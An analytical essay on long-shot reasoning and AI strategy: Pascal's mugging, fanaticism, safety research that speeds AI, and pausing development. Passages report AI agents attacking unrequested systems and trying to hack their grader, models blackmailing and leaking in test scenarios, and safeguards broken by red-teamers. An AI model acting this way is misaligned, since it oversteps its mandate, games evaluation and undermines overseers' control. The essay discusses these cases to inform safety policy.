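That seems right, but it does not restore the balance. Suppose that before hearing the pitch, Pascal gives a credence of 2 in 10 billion to a being who rewards paying and the same to one who rewards refusing. The pitch makes him doubt the powers, and the credences fall to 1 in 10 billion and 0.9 in 10 billion respectively. The remainder is the same 10,000 as before. The balance depends on whether someone with the powers would be more likely to reward those who paid than those who refused. Hiller and Hasan think not, but they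 rely on what seems plausible to Pascal, which cannot establish that the two probabilities match to one part in 100,000.

Another commenter made the asymmetry more obvious by imagining a mugger who has demanded small sums before and has always kept his word. Someone replied that if this man now claimed magic powers, he would more likely have a brain disease. That is no doubt true, but it again lowers the total without making the two sides equal.

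### Refusing without a cancellation

Most people still want to keep the wallet. Each of the other ways to justify this changes how we assign probabilities or values.

One response to Pascal's mugging is a *leverage penalty*, which penalises claims of enormous influence. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* quotes the early comment by the economist Robin Hanson from which the idea derives. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, only about one person in N can be in that position. Pascal should therefore start with a credence of about 1/N that he is that person. Since N × 1/N = 1, the threat counts for roughly one life however many victims the mugger names. But this does not obviously help with Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself.

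A cruder penalty lowers the probability of an outcome because it would be very bad. Yudkowsky objected that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. They could not assume it wouldn't just because too many people would die. In Hiller and Hasan's version of the mugging, Pascal lowers his credence in proportion to the promised reward, but the mugger then produces a crowd of associates who all make the same promise, and the expected value again grows without limit. Pascal could lower his credence more steeply, but his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

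Another response is *bounded utility*, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. If the limit is a billion units, the mugger's offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 0.1, and Pascal refuses. The drawback is that additional lives hardly count near the limit. When a commenter observed that killing an even more enormous number of puppies does not feel much worse, Yudkowsky mocked this as insensitivity to scale.

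A simpler proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that for any gamble there is some probability threshold below which a rational person need not consider an outcome. Such a person can then ignore both the mugger's promise and its mirror scenario without assuming that they are symmetric. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled basis for such a threshold and concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

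Whether a possibility falls below a threshold also depends on how finely we describe the possibilities. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants in the next few seconds. The probability for each instant is negligible, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore them all and stay where he is. Hájek and Jackson add an example from Patrick Kaczmarek, in which a warlord will release a medicine that could save millions of lives in exchange for your wallet, but only if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance is minute, yet paying the warlord seems much more reasonable than paying the mugger. It is hard to see how any threshold could separate the two cases correctly.

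### The case for accepting long shots

Some philosophers defend *fanaticism*. Hájek and Jackson define it as the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, having some larger finite good with that probability is better than having the first good for certain. Harris, in *Summary*, gives the example of a donor who has £1,500. Spending the money on mosquito nets would probably save a life. The donor could instead support a project to simulate brains on computers, which would let valuable life continue indefinitely but is probably physically impossible. A fanatic will choose the project if its success would be valuable enough.

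One reason to accept this comes from a series of trades. The first gives up saving one life for certain in return for a 90 percent chance of saving ten. Each later trade cuts the probability by another 10 percent and multiplies the number of lives by ten. Each trade looks good, but after 219 of them the chance of saving anyone is just under 1 in 10 billion, and the prize is 10²¹⁹ lives. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that we must either accept the final gamble, refuse one of the trades out of extraordinary caution, or deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

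Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism creates several other problems. For example, our ranking of two options may depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as those in ancient Egypt. We may also have to leave two options unranked even though we know how we would rank them if we learned more. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, agrees that the intuitions against long shots are untenable in full generality. But Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines the arguments of Wilkinson and of Beckstead and Thomas. Hájek and Jackson report that he considers the situation unstable, with plausible principles on both sides.

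This dispute matters to anyone who says that long shots cancel. If fanaticism is true and the long shots don't cancel exactly, they can't dismiss the remainder just because the probabilities are small. If fanaticism is false, they may be entitled to ignore the long shots on both sides because the probabilities are small, but then they don't need to claim that the long shots cancel.

### Is AI risk a long shot?

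Critics sometimes dismiss concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use the phrase for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. Some arguments about AI do closely resemble Pascal's wager. Hájek and Jackson cite Derek Leben, who argues that because AI could lead to an infinite loss, the risks of developing it outweigh the benefits. This argument has the same problem as the wager, since giving up AI might also lead to an infinite loss if AI could have prevented some other catastrophe.

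Most concern about AI requires neither infinite stakes nor very small probabilities. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within five years. We also can't be confident that humanity would long survive it. If the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence is only one in ten, the combined probability is 1 in 1,000, ten million times the mugger's 1 in 10 billion.

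A commenter on the essay objects that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any given decade is far below 1 percent, because current systems are not a route to it. Another commenter starts from a 25 percent chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5 percent per decade if spread evenly, and divides that by five to be cautious. The resulting 0.5 percent is still not a long shot. The essay's author adds that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that has already brought startling progress than in an average one. The advances of 2026 strengthen that reply.

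But the probability that one person's act prevents a catastrophe may be tiny even if the probability of the catastrophe is large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent and that a particular grant has a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference. With 8 billion people alive, the grant saves 800 lives in expectation, not counting anyone who might live later. A rule that ignores every chance below one in a million would exclude 10,000 such grants, even if together they lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Voters and people who drive less to protect the climate are in a similar position, since each has a small influence that works through ordinary causes shared by many people.

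The commenter who doubts that superintelligence is near also thinks that most AI safety research makes no measurable difference to the risk. Pointing to a 5 percent chance of catastrophe does not answer this objection, which is to the second probability, or show that the grant helps on balance. If the grant also has a 0.9 in 10 million chance of *causing* a catastrophe, its expected benefit falls from 800 lives to 80. At 1.1 in 10 million, the expected result is a net loss of 80 lives.

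## Safety research that may also speed up AI

A grant for AI safety can backfire through *capability spillover*, which is progress in AI abilities caused by work meant to make AI safer. Methods that make AI safer may also make it more useful, which attracts money and speeds the arrival of dangerous systems. Unlike a perverse god, capability spillover leaves evidence that people can look for.

### Jane's job offer

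In an "Ask Me Anything" thread on an effective altruism forum, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that for any action, someone who cares about the long-run future can point to thousands of scenarios in which it does good and thousands in which it does harm. The usual advice is to weigh them all and follow your best guess, but MacAskill wondered whether our credences are precise enough for that. Perhaps we can be confident that an act does good in the short run while denying that the expected value of its speculative effects is either positive or negative.

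His example is Jane, who is deciding whether to join the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She is confident that speeding up AI is bad, but unsure whether taking the job would speed it up or slow it down. Her credence that it would speed AI up is imprecise, ranging from 0.4 to 0.6.

MacAskill did not put values on the outcomes. Let speeding up cost 100 units, slowing down gain 100, and the safety work itself gain g. If p is the credence that the job speeds AI up, then

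expected value = g + (1 − p) × 100 − p × 100 = g + 100 − 200p.

This is g + 20 when p is 0.4 and g − 20 when p is 0.6. If g is 5, the expected value runs from −15 to 25, so it could be negative or positive. If g is 25, it runs from 5 to 45, so taking the job is better under every credence in Jane's set. Jane therefore needs to know whether her safety work does more than 20 units of good, not just whether it does some, because the effect on speed could lower the expected value by as much as 20.

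MacAskill pointed out that under a permissive rule for imprecise credences, Jane may either take the job or turn it down when it is unclear whether taking it would do more good than harm. The same would be true of almost every serious option for someone who cares about the long run. He hoped for a principle that would let her act on the effects that are definitely good, but thought it would be hard to justify.

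The researcher Carl Shulman replied that Jane's interval was suspiciously convenient. It is the only interval 0.2 wide that is centered on one half, so averaging over it makes the effects on speed cancel. If we move it down to 0.3 to 0.5, the expected value runs from g to g + 40, which is positive throughout if g is positive. If we move it up to 0.5 to 0.7, the expected value runs from g − 40 to g.

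This is a good objection to anyone who says that the effects on speed cancel. When g is 5, a credence of 0.525 is enough to wipe out the benefit of the job, and Jane has no evidence that distinguishes 0.525 from 0.5. The objection is weaker against MacAskill's own claim. An interval from 0.45 to 0.65 isn't centred on one half, but with g at 5 it is wide enough that the expected value runs from −25 to 15, so Jane still can't decide about the job.

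Shulman also doubted that there were thousands of scenarios to consider. He wrote that people often claim a proposed risk has thousands of equally plausible rivals but never produce them, and that a serious search turns up a manageable number. MacAskill answered that he had meant the many effects of a single act, not rival causes. Shulman thought that the DeepMind employee doesn't face thousands of comparable considerations either. Another participant objected that it is easy to imagine how a well-meant act could go wrong, and that nobody could list all the ways the future might go.

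Jane doesn't need to list every way her work could affect the future. Her work might change who meets whom and which children are conceived, but each story in which this does harm is matched by an equally likely one in which it does good, so these stories cancel out. She has to weigh only the considerations that have a specific reason behind them, such as that her methods will make products more useful, that someone else would have done the same work, or that her team will sometimes delay a release.

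### What a range leaves out

Shulman's remaining objection was to imprecise credences in general. He argued that replacing a number with a range throws away information and leads to worse predictions and decisions. He cited *War and Chance*, political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's book on uncertainty in international politics, for data on how large the losses are.

The data come from a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They scored each forecast by its squared error, so lower scores are better. A 60 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Then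 they divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and scored it again. The table gives the average increase in error.

| Number of bins | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters (top 2 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| 7 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |

The percentages for the superforecasters are so large partly because their original errors were tiny, but the figures in these forecasts did carry information that coarser categories would have lost. Vague words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

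It is less clear how much of this applies to Jane. For forecasts between 43 and 56 percent, close to the middle of her interval, rounding to the midpoint of one of seven bins raised the average error by only 1.3 percent. But a small loss of accuracy can still make a decision much worse. If an event has a 55 percent chance, forecasting 50 percent instead raises the expected squared error from 0.2475 to 0.25, about 1 percent. For Jane, the same 5 percentage points are worth 10 units, twice the value of her safety work when g is 5.

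A more serious difficulty is that the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues state that their data cannot show whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead. The questions were also eventually answered, so the researchers could check which forecasters' extra digits improved accuracy. The question of whether Jane's job sped up AI will never be resolved in this way, and nobody has a track record on questions of that kind.

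The study treated a range as a vague way of reporting its midpoint, so it did not test imprecise credences as philosophers understand them. A person whose credence is the whole set from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't think 0.5 is the best summary of it, and we can't tell from the results whether that person is making a mistake.

*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* proposes, as a compromise, giving a precise estimate and saying how far it would be likely to move. For instance, you might say 0.37, but that you would expect an hour's thought to raise or lower it by a factor of two. Shulman similarly allowed that when investigation is likely to change a credence, it can be worth delaying a decision to find out more. This advice helps Jane if she can learn something before she has to answer DeepMind. If she can't, she still has to pick a number, and an equally well-informed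 friend might pick a different one. If g is 5, a credence of 0.48 makes the job worth 9 and a credence of 0.55 makes it worth −5.

Jane's example also leaves out how many days her work could move the arrival of powerful AI, which matters more than the exact value of p. The example just sets the effect on speed at 100 units in either direction. People have tried to estimate the number of days for one well-known piece of safety research.

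### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) describes how he and others developed the method at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

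Paul Christiano had written about RLHF in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He did not expect RLHF to solve the safety problem, because people cannot reliably judge the consequences of a very capable system's actions, and a system might behave well until it can do serious harm. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He worked on RLHF to show it was practical, so that people would turn to the harder problems.

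The first results from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came in 2017. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished a version for language models in 2019, and a later group at OpenAI began using it in products. It made the models much more useful. According to *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, InstructGPT performed as well with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, as an earlier model with 175 billion. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its release.

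Christiano still thinks the early work did more good than harm. In his view, safety researchers learn more from building a simple solution and watching it fail than from arguing about how it would fail, and many of the more ambitious proposals use the same parts. He also thinks the work sped up AI only a little, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. More generally, safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so they should account for only a small part of its progress.

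In a footnote he added later, Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early training of language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3 percent of four years is about four days). He expects that this puts him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI in those years, but not in the top ten.

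He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have gained less time than it seems. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly, which is an *overhang*: a stock of unused computing power or methods that allows a sudden jump when a limit is lifted. A commenter replied that it would be better still if people decided not to rush forward at that point either. (Whether faster AI is bad on balance is a further dispute.)

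### A few days or a few months

Oliver Habryka gave the most detailed criticism in the comments. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between it and the much less popular GPT-3.

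Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. If one product had accounted for that much investment, he said, then the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders and a dozen other causes would together explain many times more variation in investment than there was. He also thought the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have noticed soon anyway.

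Habryka and Christiano then realized that they meant different things by "investment." Habryka meant everything companies put into AI in a year, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano accepted a share of about that size. He also corrected his own argument about the many causes. If investment varies by about $100 billion and the causes are independent, there could be 100 causes of $10 billion each, by the same square-root rule that governs repeated coin bets (100 × 10² = 100²).

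Christiano then estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment because more of it was aimed directly at general AI. He also thought ChatGPT might have made the race much worse. He said his estimate wasn't enormously far from Christiano's. The exchange had begun with one side calling the other's claim unreasonable, but a few comments later their estimates differed by a factor of about five.

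These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. To estimate RLHF's effect, we have to multiply them by its share of ChatGPT's success. Habryka put this share at half or more, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, without the reinforcement step and its successor, text-davinci-003, with it. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two suggesting that the difference was real but modest, although the models may also have learned from different data.

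Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which behaved so badly in public that he called it economically unviable. If Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best alternative to RLHF, as an outside observer guessed, then RLHF determined whether the chatbot could be sold. Others in the discussion of Christiano's post thought Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly. One commenter suggested that RLHF prevents terrible answers much more than it improves good ones. That would explain why RLHF made only a modest difference on accuracy tests but a large one commercially.

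Another critic argued, without using any estimates, that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful because of its spillover if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful effect "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". He is right, and the same reply applies to someone who says that the benefits and the spillover cancel.

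The safety benefit and the speedup can be compared because both affect how much safety work gets done in time. One harm of AI arriving a week sooner is the loss of a week of safety work. Christiano defends his estimate partly on this ground, noting that few people were working to reduce the risk in any given week of 2018. Suppose that having RLHF early was worth six extra weeks of safety work. If RLHF brought powerful AI forward by one week, the net gain is five weeks of safety work, and if it brought it forward by eight, the net loss is two.

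The benefit is also debatable. Christiano says the most compelling argument against the value of his work on RLHF is that the follow-up methods, such as debate, didn't work well on the models of the time. His estimate of the model size they needed was off by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else.

### Looking inside the models

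Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They hope, for instance, to detect a model that is deceiving its users. But people who understand how a system works can usually improve it. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked how often interpretability research had led to such improvements.

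They found few cases of interpretability research speeding up AI. They knew of no attempt to make a model more interpretable that had also made it more capable. Two papers on capabilities had cited work on "induction heads" by the AI developer Anthropic as a main motivation. Induction heads are parts of a model that continue patterns it has already seen. Interpretability tools might also help developers test changes faster. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, said that many techniques for making models interpretable make them perform worse.

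This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability had not improved capabilities because it was not yet useful for anything. Another contributor thought that safety would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that such knowledge would probably lead to huge gains in capability. If so, the benefit and the harm grow together. If a project's safety benefit is b and the harm from its spillover is r times as large, its net value is b × (1 − r). With r at 0.5, a project with a benefit of 10 is worth 5, and one with a benefit of 1,000 is worth 500. With r at 1.2, they are worth −2 and −200. A larger benefit increases the size of the net value without changing its sign, and the benefit and harm cancel only if r is exactly 1.

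Because r differs between projects, a researcher can assess it for each one. Hobbhahn and Chan expect basic insights into how models work to carry the most risk, methods for detecting a particular concept to carry less, and another example of a known mechanism to carry very little. They warn that a few findings will have most of the impact, so publishing five minor results without harm is little evidence that publishing a major sixth would be safe. They suggest showing risky results to a small trusted group first.

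Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, was willing to ask whether a result would directly help someone who builds more capable models. He thought that tracing the indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field, was too hard and too paralysing to be worth it, but he didn't claim that these effects sum to zero. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* warns against letting this attitude become a belief that no trade-off exists.

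Examples of spillover have since become easier to find. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the close study of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, with many fundamental improvements, though it defines interpretability broadly enough to include much informal analysis. Goodfire, a company founded to apply interpretability, now wants to use it to guide how models learn. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview with two Goodfire staff members, describes a detector that reads a model's internal state for signs that it is making things up. Goodfire uses the detector to steer the model and to reward it during training. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and a better product. The developers say that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

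### Do safety and capability rise together?

If safer models were always more capable, it would be hard to work on safety without also speeding up AI. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by comparing dozens of models' rankings on safety benchmarks with their rankings on a combined measure of general ability. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Two popular tests of whether people prefer a model's answers, which many researchers treated as measures of alignment, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average. A laboratory could therefore raise its "alignment" scores on these tests just by building a bigger model.

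Later studies found more mixed results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability more closely than other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strong but negative. In one bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so a better reasoner scores as less biased.

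Other measures of safety are only weakly correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks meant to make them help with harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Its experts broke one system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours for another released six months later.

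The direction can even depend on which models are in the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more knowledgeable models were better at completing tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44 across 21 models). When they expanded the sample to 40 models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, though they could not establish from the data whether the change was real. Models with similar knowledge scores but different developers often differed in safety, which fits AISI's conclusion about effort.

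Jane needs to know how adding a safety method changes a model's capability, but these correlations compare finished models and don't measure that spillover directly. A developer could measure it by training the same model with and without the method and testing both versions for safety and usefulness. The comparison of text-davinci-002 and 003 was a rough version of that experiment. The correlations do suggest where spillover is most likely. Raising a model's score on human preferences will probably make it more useful in general, while protecting it against attacks might not.

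### What Jane can estimate

Jane can replace the 100 units in her example with a rough calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,000 researchers are pushing AI forward and that Jane's safety work speeds it up a tenth as much as one of them does. Over a year, she brings powerful AI closer by

365 days × (1 / 3,000) × (1 / 10) ≈ 0.012 days,

or about 18 minutes. If 300 people work on safety and she is as productive as the average, she adds 365 / 300 ≈ 1.2 days' worth of the whole field's work. If the cost of AI arriving a day sooner is a day of lost safety work, the benefit is 100 times the cost. For the two to cancel, Jane would have to speed up AI ten times as much as a researcher who does nothing else.

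Jane might speed up AI by much more if her work turned out to be another RLHF. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, and it would bring powerful AI forward by four weeks, it adds an expected 28 / 1,000 = 0.028 days. That is more than twice her ordinary spillover, but the total of 0.04 days is still only a thirtieth of the benefit. Someone who thinks it takes 50 days of safety work to offset AI arriving one day sooner will reach the opposite conclusion, and their disagreement with Jane is about that ratio.

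Jane can investigate several of these inputs. She can ask how developers have used her team's earlier results. She can also look for similar projects at companies with no links to the safety field, to judge whether others would have done the same work without her. Habryka wanted this evidence for RLHF. Finally, she can choose a project whose spillover is small relative to its benefit.

Jane can't use this method to estimate how her work would affect the behavior of companies and governments. Habryka worried less about the weeks than about ChatGPT drawing Microsoft and Google into a race, which he thought would make regulation harder. A commenter replied that large companies often favor rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden breakthroughs might alarm the public into demanding regulation. Neither story is exactly offset by an opposite one, so if Jane's work could plausibly set off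 such a race, she has no grounds for treating these effects as zero.

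## Pausing or accelerating AI development

Jane was confident that bringing powerful AI closer is bad, and doubted only whether her job would do it. Other people also doubt that bringing it closer is bad. Slowing AI down would give researchers and governments more time, but it could also hand the lead to less careful developers, and people would go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Someone who finds all these arguments plausible may conclude that they cancel out. Some of the uncertainty is about AI, but some comes from the word "pause", which covers policies with very different effects.

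### What extra time would buy

Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. Amodei believes an extra year or two of such work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

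One of his reasons is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The other is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted code they had not seen before. The models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators saw Anthropic's internal data. They found that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and they think most of this speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.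 They stress their uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. But if safety research hasn't sped up to match, each year of it now has to deal with about two years' worth of new capabilities.

Governments also need time to negotiate treaties. A participant in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI pointed out that climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, and that even nuclear arms talks between two countries last three or four years once they begin. If powerful AI arrives sooner than that, any treaty about it will come too late.

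People who want to slow AI development disagree about how much time is enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. If Lifland is right, a short pause would provide only a small part of the benefit.

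### Progress stored up during a pause

The most common technical objection to a pause is that it creates an overhang. Suppose a law bans large training runs for two years but allows everything else. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding better methods. When the ban ends, developers combine the new chips and methods and make a single large jump in capabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods triple what developers get from the same chips each year. After two years of the ban, they can get nine times as much. They would have reached the same point without the ban, so this overhang does not make AI more advanced than it would have been by then. The harm is that society skips the intermediate models, in which problems would have shown up while they were still small.

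An overhang can also eliminate the delay. In the extreme case where developers catch up completely as soon as the ban ends, AI that would have become dangerous in the fifth year still does so despite a ban during the first two. The same ban gains up to two years if it begins just before the dangerous point. So the objection is much stronger against an early pause than against a late one.

Recent evidence shows that a pause on only the largest training runs would leave the largest overhang. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A law banning only training runs above that size would have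 allowed all of those models and much of the research behind later ones. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise attributes a very large part of the acceleration to more efficient use of computing power.

Limits on other quantities have similar gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to rely more on that stage, which has its own alignment problems, and they could improve their methods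 while they waited.

A pause can shrink the overhang if it also slows the search for methods. Testing new ideas takes computing power, which Kaplan still considers perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log everything their chips do and move most of those chips to other work. In its example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power. If that cut the yearly improvement in the invented case from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the improvement accumulated over two years would be a factor of 2.25 instead of 9.

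### Losing the lead

Another objection to pausing is that only careful developers will stop. Amodei holds that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. But he concedes that staying ahead also accelerates the field.

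The size of this effect depends on how the risks differ between developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 70 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. For its careless rival the figures are 30 percent and 20 percent. The total risk is

(0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 13%.

The careful company now stops for a year on its own. It uses the time to lower its own risk to 8 percent, but its chance of being first drops to 40 percent. The total becomes

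(0.4 × 8%) + (0.6 × 20%) = 15.2%,

so the pause has made things worse. If the rival's risk had also been 10 percent, the same pause would have lowered the total from 10 percent to 9.2 percent. Some people think that superintelligence built soon would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it. For them the lead is worth almost nothing, and the racing argument fails.

A company can avoid the problem by pausing for no longer than its lead, but leads are short. In the pseudonymous forum essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month available for such a pause. Lifland thinks that the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

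### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing, and that delaying it would therefore lead to more deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

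Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, they will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

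People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today and g the fraction by which it falls each year, so that after t years it is p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ. In Bostrom's basic model, the expected remaining years of life are

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p₀(1 − g)ᵗ) × 1,400.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of the launch by more than the risk of dying in the meantime. If the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points. People have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, which multiplied by the 80 percent chance that an immediate launch would have saved them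 also gives about 2 points. The two are nearly equal, so the best delay is only eight months.

Bostrom's formula for the best launch time gives these delays for other values:

| Risk today | Falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

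Long delays are best only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then test that system directly. On this assumption, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. The point about overhang also favors a late pause.

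One reader objected that Bostrom never asks how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does acknowledge that such progress could change the best time to launch superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, a launch in 50 years might be best, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it.

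Bostrom also suggests that people's wishes for their relatives might total "roughly a wash", because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. The symmetry gives this some support, since every grandchild who worries about a grandparent has a grandparent who may worry about them. But the wishes cancel only if they are equally strong, and he offers no evidence that they are.

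### Other dangers, and how the future ends

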